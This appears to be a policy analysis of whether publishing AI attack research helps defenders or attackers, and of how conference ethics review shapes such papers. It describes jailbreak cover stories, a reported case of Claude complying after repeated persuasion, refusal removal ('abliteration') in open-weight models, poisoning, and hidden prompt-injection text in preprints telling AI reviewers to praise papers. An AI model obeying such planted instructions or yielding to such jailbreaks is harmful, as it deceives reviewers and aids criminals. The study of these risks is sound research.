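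Comparing the GCG results of 2023 with the best models of 2026 does not show whether the papers in between improved defences. The two measurements are not comparable, since the first is a success rate for a few strings and the second is the price of an automated search. Even a consistent measurement would not show what caused the change.

Models were becoming more resistant before GCG was published, so its publication cannot explain that improvement. In the paper's tests, the attack succeeded 48 per cent of the time on an early Claude model and 2 per cent on Claude 2, which Anthropic had released before the paper came out. GPT-4 also resisted the attack better than GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suggested that the trend might be partly an illusion. They had tuned their strings on Vicuna, which was trained on replies from ChatGPT, so the strings may have worked especially well on GPT-3.5. They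 also suspected that Claude's website screened requests before they reached the model.

Since then, other things have also led companies to improve their defences. Companies employ their own testers, pay outsiders for private reports, and watch how people misuse their products. Any of these could reveal an attack that also appears in a paper. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5, one of the best-documented recent fixes, followed a private report from Amazon, which had published nothing.

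Publication alone is unlikely to explain the differences on the leaderboard. All four companies could read the same papers, yet the cost of breaking their models differed by more than a hundredfold. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already existed, and anyone could find some components of the successful jailbreaks on public forums in about 15 minutes. It attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence. Published research may have helped the companies that made this investment, but it did not lead the others to do the same.

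This does not show that publication had no effect. All four models, including the two weakest, might be worse without it. Published attacks may also help customers and governments pressure companies, which could lead to spending on safeguards years later. Such an effect would be very hard to trace to any particular paper.

Researchers could measure part of the effect by comparing published attacks with similar ones that they keep secret. Suppose that over a year the success rate of the published attacks falls from 60 to 10 per cent, while that of the secret ones falls from 60 to 25 per cent. General improvement would then probably account for about 35 points of the fall for published attacks, and publication for the other 15 or so. MLCommons and FAR.AI both hold attacks back, so they already have some of the material for such a comparison.

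A fair test of whether publication improves defences would compare published attacks with similar unpublished ones. Researchers tend to withhold their most dangerous attacks, which companies may also work hardest to fix, so comparing the attacks they chose to publish with those they withheld could be misleading. A team with 20 similar jailbreaks could avoid this problem by choosing ten at random to publish. The team would also have to report either all 20 privately to developers or none, because otherwise the comparison would also measure the effect of private reporting.

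Even then, the comparison could miss the benefit of publication if it led to a good defence. If a developer used the ten published jailbreaks to train a filter that blocked the whole class, the filter would also stop the ten secret ones, and the team would see no difference between the two groups. The team would need to publish some whole classes of attack and keep others secret, choosing classes different enough that a defence against one would not stop the other.

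## Do attackers use published research?

The main objection to publishing an attack is that criminals will use it. To show that this has happened, an investigator needs evidence of three things:

- Use: an attacker used a particular technique.
- Origin: the technique came from a published paper, directly or through someone who had read it.
- Need: without the paper, the attacker would not have had the technique, or would have had it much later.

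Attackers' use of a technique is the easiest thing to establish, because the operator of a hosted model can log what people type. Showing that the technique came from a paper requires some trace of the paper, such as a prompt copied word for word or a tool that runs the published code. Similarity alone is not enough, because researchers often test techniques that are already popular online, and the attacker and the paper may have the same source.

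Investigators can only estimate whether an attacker needed a published paper, based on what else the attacker could have tried. Shevlane and Dafoe call this question counterfactual possession. Without evidence that the attacker needed the paper, a case may still be a serious crime, but it does not show that publishing the paper did any harm.

### Cover stories in the threat reports

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all track people who misuse AI, and most of the jailbreaks they describe are cover stories. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a hacking group that told Google's Gemini to act as a security expert auditing a router. The group wanted help finding flaws that would let it run code on the device without logging in. The Android malware PROMPTSPY, which uses Gemini to operate a victim's phone, has a built-in prompt that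 also starts by giving the model a harmless role.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers who posed as students or security researchers. Joyce, a Google vice-president, wrote about an attacker who appeared to learn a working pretext from an exchange with Gemini, without needing a paper or a forum.

Attackers can also get past a model's refusals through persistence. HEAL Security recounts a Bloomberg report on a hacker who asked Claude, in Spanish, to play an "elite hacker" in a simulated bug-bounty programme. Claude refused at first but complied after repeated persuasion, producing thousands of reports with scripts for finding and exploiting flaws. When Claude reached its limits, the hacker switched to ChatGPT.

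These techniques resemble the framings that *ADVERSA* tested, but those framings are well known, so the resemblance shows only that researchers study what people do. A nonsense string of the kind GCG produces would be much better evidence that an attack came from research, since hardly anyone would come up with one without the paper, its code or a similar search program. None of the attackers described above used such a string.

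Many people who misuse AI do not need a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

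A test by Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, suggests that violent attackers may not need much skill either. The test, described in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), put harmful requests to 27 models, one message at a time and without jailbreaks. About a third of nearly 2,500 replies gave meaningful help. When the person claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent. An attacker who can get help by making that claim has little reason to read conference papers.

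In the case Anthropic reports that most resembles academic research, an unnamed competing AI laboratory tried to obtain Claude's internal reasoning, which Anthropic partly hides so that others cannot train their models on it. The laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and then used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Some of the techniques may have come from published papers, but an organisation that can run such an experiment can also find new ones itself.

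OpenAI's reports contain less about jailbreaks. *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts that were developing malware and linked them to Russian-speaking criminal groups through a Telegram channel. Two later reports, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, are largely about scams and covert political influence. These operations can often do without a jailbreak because a request for a flirtatious message or a news article looks harmless.

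According to the blog OpenClaw AI, Microsoft reported in March 2026 that North Korean groups were using jailbroken models to write malware and invent identities. If this secondhand account is accurate, the groups seem likely to have used jailbreaks, but nothing in it suggests that they got their techniques from papers.

### Published tools

Attackers use published security work when it is ready to run. Anthropic reports that freely available programs such as PentAGI, which organises AI agents to carry out hacking tasks, now give anyone much of what a suspected state-sponsored group built for itself in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a group with suspected links to China using two similar tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform.

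Other attackers reuse old reports of flaws. Google saw attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude that contains knowledge from more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities, which a Chinese bug-reporting website collected between 2010 and 2016. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, appeared to collect bug reports from HackerOne before attacking particular companies. One of them also claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting bugs to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

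In these cases, it is fairly clear that attackers used published material and where it came from, though the material was software and bug reports, not jailbreak papers. The cases suggest that a paper's code is more likely to reach criminals than its argument. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports in its November 2026 edition that attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompting to systems of several autonomous agents, which they can assemble from public parts. This shift may strengthen the effect, but agents can also rebuild a jailbreak from its description, so withholding code would not always keep a technique out of such a system.

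### Jailbreaks for sale

Criminals also trade jailbreaks with each other. Cato Networks, a security company, followed a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim (Infosecurity Magazine, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*). On 31 March 2026, Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum with six named methods for getting past Claude Opus's safety filters. By 21 June, Trim was selling AI Pentest Checker, a product with the jailbreaks built in. Trim had bought access to Claude from a Telegram reseller for $4.

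Barton-Cooper and Gleave probably have this case in mind when they write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. The claim that they used them is well supported, but it is unclear where the method came from, since a method with a name could come from a paper, another forum or Trim's own experiments. Trim's customers get a working product, so they don't need to understand the jailbreak inside it or know who discovered it.

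In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described other underground services that resell jailbroken versions of commercial models. If one seller reads a paper and builds the method into such a service, hundreds of customers could use the method without reading the paper. The number of criminals who follow the research is therefore a poor estimate of how many could end up using it.

Claims on these forums need some caution, because people who are selling jailbreaks or looking for status have reason to exaggerate. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), for example, describes a hacker who claimed to have got past Claude Fable 5's restrictions within a day of the model's release.

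### Boko Haram's training courses

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, trains its members in jailbreaking. These reports come from a study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the group's two factions, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The former members said that the Islamic State group had offered training in prompting and jailbreaking since 2023 and had taught Boko Haram commanders. Both factions set up units to work with AI.

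Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the interviewees described jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts. Arise TV's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, which summarises a New York Times report, adds that they disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects. The group asked AI tools for ideas after a defensive trench thwarted an attack on a military base.

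Juelich's evidence is valuable because it comes from users, whereas companies saw only part of what happened. But it depends on the memories of people who have left the group, and checking what the models told them would require chat logs. Analysts and US officials doubt AI will transform terrorism overnight, because terrorist groups usually adopt technology cautiously, according to a New York Times report quoted by ASIS International.

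Published papers probably made little difference here. The commanders learned from foreign trainers, who could have read research, but disguising a request about bombs as a school project doesn't require any. The interviewees were last involved in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, so their accounts can't show whether the group used the many jailbreak papers that came out later. Their accounts may also understate what the group can do now. Juelich told AFP that terrorists had adopted AI "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought" (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*).

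### Models that no longer refuse

The clearest path from a paper to widespread use involves open-weight models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single internal pattern largely controlled refusal in all 13 open-weight chat models they examined. The finding showed how shallow safety training can be, but it also meant that anyone with a model's parameters could switch off most refusals.

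The team described the result in a blog post in April 2024 and posted the preprint in June. By the middle of June, hobbyists were sharing models modified with the technique, which they called "abliteration", and a tutorial on Hugging Face, the main website for open-weight models, credited the research. When NeurIPS accepted the paper later that year, rejecting it could no longer have kept the finding from anyone.

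*Guardrails Under Test* reports that modified models now circulate on the same websites as the originals and are just as easy to download. People have stripped the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and someone has shown that this can be done to Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. Two of the 27 models that Tech Against Terrorism tested had lost their safety training, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the harmful requests. When Moonshot AI released the parameters of the much larger Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, nobody outside the company knew whether its safeguards could be removed in the same way.

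The origin of these modified models is unusually well documented because the hobbyists had no reason to hide it. It is harder to show that attackers use the models, because people also download them to write violent fiction, test security or avoid unjustified refusals. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI helped with a real plot or attack, involving at least 11 tools and linked to over 70 deaths. Those cases cover AI tools of every kind, so they do not establish that anyone used a modified model.

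Attackers only partly needed the 2024 finding to remove refusals. People could already do this by training a model further, and *Guardrails Under Test* cites an experiment that did so to a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200, reducing its refusal rate to about 1 per cent. The 2024 finding gave people another method, which needs no training data. It probably increased the number of people who could make such a model, and once one of them uploads it, people who can't make their own can download it. But the modification can make a model less capable, which limits its value to an attacker.

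The paper may still have been worth publishing as a warning to developers, but a reviewer could not have counted on a fix, even for future models. No developer of open-weight models has convincingly demonstrated refusal behavior that people cannot remove.

### Hidden instructions in papers

Some researchers have attacked peer review itself. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries. The authors used white or tiny text to tell any AI model that read the paper to review it favourably. This technique, called prompt injection, differs from a jailbreak because the model's user does not write the instruction and may not know it is there.

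ICML ruled that month that hiding such a prompt to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct. Its reviewers were not supposed to use AI to write reviews, so the prompts should have had no effect, but ICML compared hiding one to offering a bribe to someone who is forbidden to take it. ICML's current *Peer-review Ethics* rules forbid any attempt at prompt injection. The conference can reject every paper by any of the offending paper's authors, even those who did not know about the prompt.

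The hidden prompts are a confirmed use of an attack outside the laboratory. Many of the people responsible were computer scientists, who could easily have read about prompt injection in papers. But publication probably made little difference, because they could also have seen it on social media, or thought of it themselves after realising that some reviewers paste whole papers into a chatbot.

In 2026, ICML used the same technique to catch reviewers who broke its rules on AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's two policies, one that banned AI and one that let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their writing. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban.

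The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, telling AI models to include two phrases in their review. The phrases were chosen at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. There are over 14 billion possible pairs, so a human reviewer was extremely unlikely to use the right two by accident. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

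The trap caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They had written 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total. ICML removed those reviews and rejected 497 submissions linked to the reviewers, about 2 per cent of all submissions. For 51 reviewers, more than half of their work showed signs of AI, and ICML deleted the rest of their reviews and dismissed them.

Agarwal and colleagues concede that the trap is easy to avoid and that people knew about it for almost the whole review period. It still caught reviewers who copied a model's answer without much thought. Attackers can count on similar carelessness, so a well-known technique can still do harm.

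ICML based its method on earlier research by Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah. This is also one of the few cases where we can be certain both that a method was used and which research it came from, because the organisers named their source, which criminals have no reason to do.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

There are few well-documented cases of data poisoning outside research. In 2018, Elie Bursztein, who worked on preventing abuse at Google, said that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts over the preceding winter to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. People also often cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Microsoft withdrew it within a day in March 2016, after users got it to write racist abuse. Neither attack required published research, because the attackers could see that the system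 responded to what users told it.

Nightshade is the clearest example of research leading directly to use, and it meets all three conditions if the artists who use the app count as attackers. Whether their pictures have damaged any company's model is a separate question, and companies have little reason to announce such damage.

Attacks on AI companies' software are better documented, but they are not data poisoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a group called TeamPCP that compromised software that AI systems depend on, then tried to use it to get into victims' wider networks. Such an attack could give someone access to training data, but the aims Google describes were more conventional, including ransomware and extortion.

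Backdoors are hidden by design, and even a developer who finds strange text in the training data may not be able to tell whether someone planted it deliberately. An attacker could also plant text today for a model that a company will train next year. The small number of known cases could therefore mean either that poisoning is rare or that it has gone unnoticed.

### The cases compared

| Case | Did an attacker use the technique? | Did it come from a paper? | Did the attacker need the paper? |
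|---|---|---|---|
| Cover stories in company threat reports | Yes | No evidence; researchers and attackers use the same ones | Very unlikely |
| Trim's jailbreaks for Claude | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Boko Haram's jailbreaks | Probably, according to former members | Unknown; foreign trainers taught them | Unlikely for the techniques described |
| Open-weight models with refusals removed | Many people use them; criminal use is unclear | Yes | Partly; other methods already existed |
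| Hidden prompts for AI reviewers | Yes | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Nightshade | Yes, if artists count as attackers | Yes | Yes, for most users |

### Why misuse goes uncounted

No case of criminal jailbreaking in the table satisfies all three conditions. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because investigators would miss most of them even if they were common.

Companies publish only part of what they find. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so it might leave out a criminal who copied a familiar prompt from a paper. A company also sees only its own service, while attackers move between models. Some hide behind other people's accounts; one political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so the activity seemed to come from the keys' owners.

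Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any provider. Prosecutions reveal some of this use, but only months or years later, and only if investigators find the conversations. Outsiders who discover a jailbreak in circulation may also have nowhere to report it, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Cisco's Talos group of prompts and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. The logs came from several companies' tools and showed hackers of all skill levels easily getting past safeguards. Such logs avoid the selection bias of company reports, but they overrepresent hackers careless enough to expose them.

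Even with a complete log, a company can rarely tell where someone learned a technique. Suppose companies detect one in five cases in which a criminal uses a jailbreak from a paper, publicly describe half of those, and trace one in ten of the described cases to the paper. One case in 100 would then become a documented example. If there were n cases, the chance of finding no documented examples would be 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent for ten cases, 37 per cent for 100 and 5 per cent for 300. On these invented but not unreasonable figures, a lack of documented examples would be good evidence that there weren't hundreds of cases, but almost no evidence that there weren't ten.

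Companies could better estimate whether attackers use published research by searching their existing logs for prompts from a paper and comparing the weeks before and after it appeared. A sudden rise in their use after publication, excluding researchers repeating the experiment, would suggest that the paper had spread the technique. If the prompts were common before publication, the paper was probably not the source.

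Authors could borrow ICML's idea by putting an unusual but harmless phrase in each published prompt and privately telling AI companies what to look for. Companies could then recognize the prompt when someone pasted it unchanged. This would give them their first direct count of how often people copy a published jailbreak, though it would miss people who rewrote the prompt and could not show whether an attacker would have succeeded without the paper.

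## Does ethics review change what is published?

An ethics review of an attack paper might prompt its authors to warn a developer, remove some prompts or explain the risks better, and in rare cases the conference rejects the paper. These effects are easier to see than whether an approved paper helped a criminal, which reviewers rarely find out. Conferences mostly publish counts of flags and rejections, which leave out changes that authors made quietly and papers they decided not to submit.

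### What authors told developers and readers

The survey by Lent and colleagues is the best baseline for attack papers. They searched the ACL's archive for papers on adversarial inputs, backdoors and attacks that recover private data from a model. Of the 80 papers, 60 dated from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They read the sections of each paper where authors usually discuss ethics, then searched the rest of the text for words such as "ethic", "disclose" and "contact".

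Of the 80 peer-reviewed papers examined, 41 did not discuss ethics. None reported warning the developer through coordinated disclosure, and 36 per cent also had no usable public code, which left other defenders without a working attack from those papers to test against.

Only 37 per cent of the papers mentioned that someone might misuse the work. Papers on backdoors were the most likely to do so and papers on adversarial inputs the least. Some teams that proposed defences claimed that nobody could misuse a defence, while another team warned that attackers could study its defence to evade it.

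Many of the models were old or trained by the researchers themselves, which makes the lack of disclosure less alarming. Lent and colleagues point out that two of the older models, Google's BERT and Meta's RoBERTa, are still in heavy use, so the researchers could have contacted both companies. But a warning about a model that its developer no longer improves would probably achieve little. Other researchers may have found no way to report a flaw. Lent and colleagues cite an example of good practice from outside the 80 papers, in which a team told OpenAI that it had worked out how to steal part of a commercial language model, and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

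The search terms did not include "jailbreak", and all the papers came out before the ACL's 30-day rule took effect in April 2025. Repeating the survey on later papers could show whether authors follow the rule.

Security papers mention disclosure much more often than language papers. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found that 257 (22 per cent) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. At that rate, about 18 of the 80 language papers would have done so. Yet 73 per cent of the security papers did not discuss ethics, compared with 51 per cent of the language papers. Many of the security papers were theoretical or proposed better designs, so there was no flaw to report. Still, the comparison suggests that researchers in a field can regularly warn companies about flaws without writing much about ethics.

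Disclosure practices still vary widely in recent jailbreak research. Of the 2026 papers already described, *ADVERSA* warned no companies and withheld its exact prompts, while *Jailbreak Foundry* linked to its code. *Unvalidated Trust*, from 2025, warned every affected provider. These papers are only examples, so they cannot show which practice is most common. Readers also can't usually tell from a finished paper whether a reviewer asked for any of these steps.

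### What NeurIPS did with flagged papers

NeurIPS began ethics review in 2020 with 22 ethics reviewers. They assessed only papers that had strong technical reviews and an ethics flag, according to the conference's account, quoted in the blog Computational Complexity (2021). Thirteen papers met both conditions, and NeurIPS rejected four of them.

The next year, NeurIPS assigned ethics reviewers to every flagged paper, however weak, so that all authors could learn from the comments. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference accepted eight papers on condition that they were changed, and all eight were eventually published. It rejected one because the necessary changes could not have been made before the final deadline. Ethics review therefore formally affected the decision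 on nine papers, about 3 per cent of those flagged.

Ethics review probably influenced more than nine papers. Authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews, and some made significant improvements. NeurIPS accepted 16 per cent of flagged papers, compared with about 26 per cent of all submissions. This gap is weak evidence that flags hurt a paper's chances, since some reviewers flagged papers they simply disliked, for example because the results were badly presented.

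| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Ethics reviewers | Outcomes that NeurIPS published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 reviewed; total flagged not given | 22 | 4 rejected |
| 2021 | 9,122 (main track) | 265 | 105 | 8 accepted on conditions, 1 rejected |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 128 | Rejection or conditional acceptance recommended for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 396 | None |
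| 2025 | 21,575 | Not given | 641 | None |

The count for 2022 comes from a table in NeurIPS (2023). Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) had counted 500 flagged papers in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*. By either count, the share of submissions that reviewers flagged fell in 2023, and NeurIPS interpreted this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Most of the fall was in the datasets and benchmarks track, where the rate dropped from 25 to 11 per cent. In the main track, it fell from 3.5 to 3.2 per cent.

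NeurIPS has since grown much larger, as its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes. The conference's fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers but not the number of flagged papers. At the 2023 rate, about 800 papers would have been flagged.

In the main track, reviewers flagged 51 papers for privacy and security in 2021, 63 in 2022 and 91 in 2023. These counts don't separate attack papers from the rest, and the category also covers consent and personal data. Part of the 2023 increase may come from a change to the form, which required reviewers to choose at least one area that year. In 2022, they had flagged 80 papers without naming any.

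The chairs knew in 2021 that some authors attacked publicly deployed systems without adequately warning the people responsible, which Bengio and colleagues list among the most common problems that ethics reviewers found. However, the ethics reviewers were better suited to other problems. Of the 105 reviewers, 92 had expertise in discrimination and bias, which was a concern in 34 papers, while only 34 had expertise in privacy and security, which was a concern in 51 papers.

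### Papers that authors did not take further

Authors who use the ACL's shared review system receive their reviews before choosing whether to commit a paper to a particular conference, which then makes the final decision. In the ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs of that year's main conference say they checked most of 391 flagged papers and decided that 75 needed a full ethics review. The completed reviews recommended rejecting four papers and found major issues in 27, minor issues in 24 and no issues in one.

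Only one of the four papers recommended for rejection went on to the conference, which rejected it. The chairs then traced 26 papers with serious issues. Authors committed seven of these to the conference, which accepted three. Authors committed 19 of the 24 papers with minor issues, and the conference accepted 12.

Only 27 per cent of authors who had received serious ethical criticism continued with their submissions, compared with 79 per cent of other authors. The criticism may have persuaded some authors to stop or revise. But the criticised papers may also have had worse technical reviews, and their authors could have gone to another conference. The chairs did not track the papers elsewhere. If ethics review does discourage authors at this stage, counting only the conference's rejections would miss most of the effect.

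The chairs also named attacks on language models as one of the three most noticeable themes in the papers they saw. They recommended that researchers notify companies before publishing and give them a chance to fix the flaw. The ACL's 30-day rule took effect the following April. The chairs' report does not show that their recommendation led to the rule, but ethics reviewers who keep seeing the same omission are well placed to argue for a rule against it, and a rule that applies to every author could easily do more good than rejecting a few papers.

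### Which papers get an ethics review

An ethics review depends on an ordinary reviewer noticing a problem, and reviewers are inconsistent. In 2021, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees to see how often they agreed. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That overlap is larger than random flagging would have produced (less than one paper on average), but a paper flagged by one committee still had only about a 13 per cent chance of being flagged by the other.

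The ethics reviewers also disagreed about 26 per cent of the papers that received two ethics reviews, as calculated from the percentages that Bengio and colleagues give. Both reviewers found an ethical issue in about 39 per cent of these papers, and neither found one in about 35 per cent. Whether an author has to remove prompts might therefore depend on who reviews the paper.

Instructions to reviewers seem to matter as well. At NAACL (2021), reviewers received a list of ethics questions for each paper, and they sent 8 per cent of main-track submissions to the ethics committee. At NeurIPS that year, the figure was 3 per cent. But reviewers who flag more papers may not flag them more accurately. Luccioni and colleagues describe 115 papers that NeurIPS reviewers flagged in 2022 without choosing a category. The organisers had to check each by hand, and found no apparent ethical issue in 103.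 Alikhani and Prabhakaran complain that many ACL reviewers flag papers just because a section is missing.

The NeurIPS chairs searched submissions for keywords to find papers that reviewers had missed. The keywords covered datasets that their creators had withdrawn and sensitive subjects such as surveillance and facial recognition. The searches they describe did not target attacks, but "jailbreak" and "backdoor" would be easy to add, since authors usually use these words in the title or abstract. An organiser could then check whether each paper states whom its authors told about the attack and when. That check takes a few minutes and does not require expertise in ethics.

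One security researcher interviewed by Hantke and colleagues suggested that ethics committees should also read a random sample of papers. This would show how much reviewers overlook, though a small sample would give only a rough estimate. Suppose NeurIPS chose 100 unflagged papers at random and found serious problems in two. Across 20,000 unflagged papers, that would suggest about 400 with serious problems, but the true number could plausibly be from 50 to 1,400. The organisers would learn more about attack papers from the same 100 reviews if they identified those papers first and sampled only from them.

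### When everyone must write about ethics

Conferences can also try to reach authors before review. Hantke and colleagues searched papers from the four leading security conferences for terms related to ethics. Such terms were largely absent until the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3 per cent of papers, ranging from 16.5 per cent at CCS to 28.3 per cent at USENIX Security. The increase may partly reflect a growing number of studies on people, whose authors have long written about consent, so it does not show that researchers who publish attacks changed their habits.

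USENIX Security made a discussion of ethics compulsory for its 2025 conference. The requirement caught many authors off guard, and the first cycle had a rejection rate of more than 20 per cent, mainly because papers lacked ethics sections. That rate reflects how many people overlooked a new requirement, not how much security research was unethical or how much harm the conference prevented.

Hantke and colleagues asked ten senior and ten junior researchers what they thought of such measures. More than half said writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their work. One, recalling the 2025 conference, said, "I thought more about ethics than I did for any other conference". One interviewee argued that the papers with the most ethical problems come from researchers who do not realise that ethics applies to their work. These researchers would not write an optional statement, which is a good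 reason to make it compulsory.

But two of the junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared strict ethics rules to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords or choose weaker ones. Another expected the problem to fade as authors got used to the requirement and thought reviewers could address it in their comments. People who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most, so careless compliance may be more common than these interviews suggest.

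The ACL's conferences have a similar problem with their checklist. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the answers for 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025. They found that 53 per cent of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. When authors answered "no" to a question, nearly 45 per cent of the explanations were poor, often very short or blank. About 6 per cent of the checklists contained contradictory answers.

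Those papers cover all kinds of language research. A new way of analysing grammar may have few risks worth discussing, so the 53 per cent figure doesn't measure how many attack researchers ignored a real danger. The contradictions and blank explanations are better evidence that many authors filled in the form without much thought. Authors also have some reason to give the answers they think reviewers want. Jinnath and Zhao describe an earlier study of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, although this may be because careful authors write better papers.

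Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for explanations. This would prevent blank answers, but a language model can produce 50 words about societal impact as easily as five. Factual questions would probably work better for attack papers:

- Which developers did you contact, and on what date?
- What did they reply?
- Which prompts, code or model outputs are you withholding?
- Who can get them, and who decides?

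Authors could use a language model to write fluent answers to these questions too, but they would still have to supply or invent the date on which they emailed a company. Inventing a date is misconduct, which the ethics chairs could investigate by asking for the email, whereas it is hard to penalise authors for a vague paragraph.

### When the attack is already public

Conference review often starts after publication, and this is its biggest limit. By mid-June 2024, hobbyists were already using Arditi and colleagues' method to remove refusals from open-weight models. NeurIPS (2024), which later accepted the paper, scheduled its main-track ethics reviews for 15 to 26 July, so any advice to withhold the method would have come about a month too late.

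Some influential attacks don't depend on a conference, as the GCG paper seems to show. Lent and colleagues used citations to estimate the size of the field and found 2,782 publications on the security of language technology, only about 200 of them at the ACL's main venues. Even if the ACL enforced its rules perfectly, it would have no influence over most of this research.

A conference can accept a troubling paper and print a warning on its first page, but the preprint usually circulates without the warning. Rejection doesn't always prevent publication either. One researcher told Hantke and colleagues that one of the four leading security conferences had rejected a paper on ethical grounds and another had accepted it.

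However, rejection can still hurt researchers. Two of those interviewed dismissed the worry that a rejected paper will come out elsewhere, because papers at lesser venues have "basically no impact" and do little for an academic career. That is a good argument that rejection deters researchers, but it is less reassuring about attackers, who don't care where a working jailbreak was published.

The threat of rejection can therefore help most if it affects what authors do before they post anything. The ACL's 30-day rule covers preprints for this reason. To enforce it, someone has to compare the preprint's date with the date the authors contacted the developer. Program chairs can do this because they know the authors' names, but it is hard for reviewers, who are not supposed to identify them.

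Ethics reviewers can still be useful once a preprint is out. The authors may not have released their code or the model's harmful replies yet, and the reviewers can advise against releasing them. They can also ask the authors to contact a company that has not noticed the paper. Some authors wait for the conference's decision before posting a preprint, and rejecting their papers might delay the attack. The published NeurIPS reports don't record how many flagged papers were already online, so how often ethics reviewers had that chance is unknown.

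### Reviewing a project before it starts

Conference committees also see research too late to change how it was done. The researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed pointed out that authors can often fix a missing disclosure during review but cannot undo the mistreatment of people in an experiment. In the hypocrite commits case, the kernel developers had already spent their time on the patches when IEEE S&P received the paper.

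Lent and colleagues want researchers to consider harm from the planning stage, and they support a proposal that funding agencies require ethical assessments throughout a project. Hantke and colleagues describe two other ideas. Researchers could pre-register a study by filing their plan before they begin, as medical researchers do. Several institutions could also share a review board with enough technical knowledge to judge security research.

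Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford introduced early reviews of projects and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. If so, conference ethics review may have had more effect on work never submitted to NeurIPS than on the papers reviewers flagged. But this is the organisers' own account of their influence, and they do not say which projects changed as a result.

An early review of a jailbreak project could settle who may read the model's harmful replies, where the team will store them, which companies it will contact and how long it will wait before publishing. Teams and reviewers can agree on these things more easily before there is a deadline to meet or an exciting result to announce. For a poisoning project, early reviewers could insist on a simulation instead of an experiment on the public web, while the team can still choose the safer method with little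 extra work.

Nobody knows in advance what the team will find. A plan to publish all successful prompts might be sensible if they give only trivial help, but reckless if one of them reliably produces instructions for a weapon. The team would therefore need a second check after it has results and before it posts a preprint. A knowledgeable colleague from outside the project could do this quickly by reading the draft, looking at the most dangerous examples and confirming that the team has warned the right companies.

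University review boards are poorly suited to either check. They often lack technical expertise, and researchers in many countries have no such board. Under US rules, IRBs should also not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Misuse by someone who reads about a jailbreak could well count as such an effect, so an IRB might approve the experiment without considering the main danger.

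Authors whose work most needs an ethics committee may not have thought about ethics enough to ask for advice. Two senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that a service that answered authors' ethical questions in advance had closed because few people used it. Three junior researchers still wanted to consult a committee about their ideas, but at least four senior ones thought that committees did not have the time.

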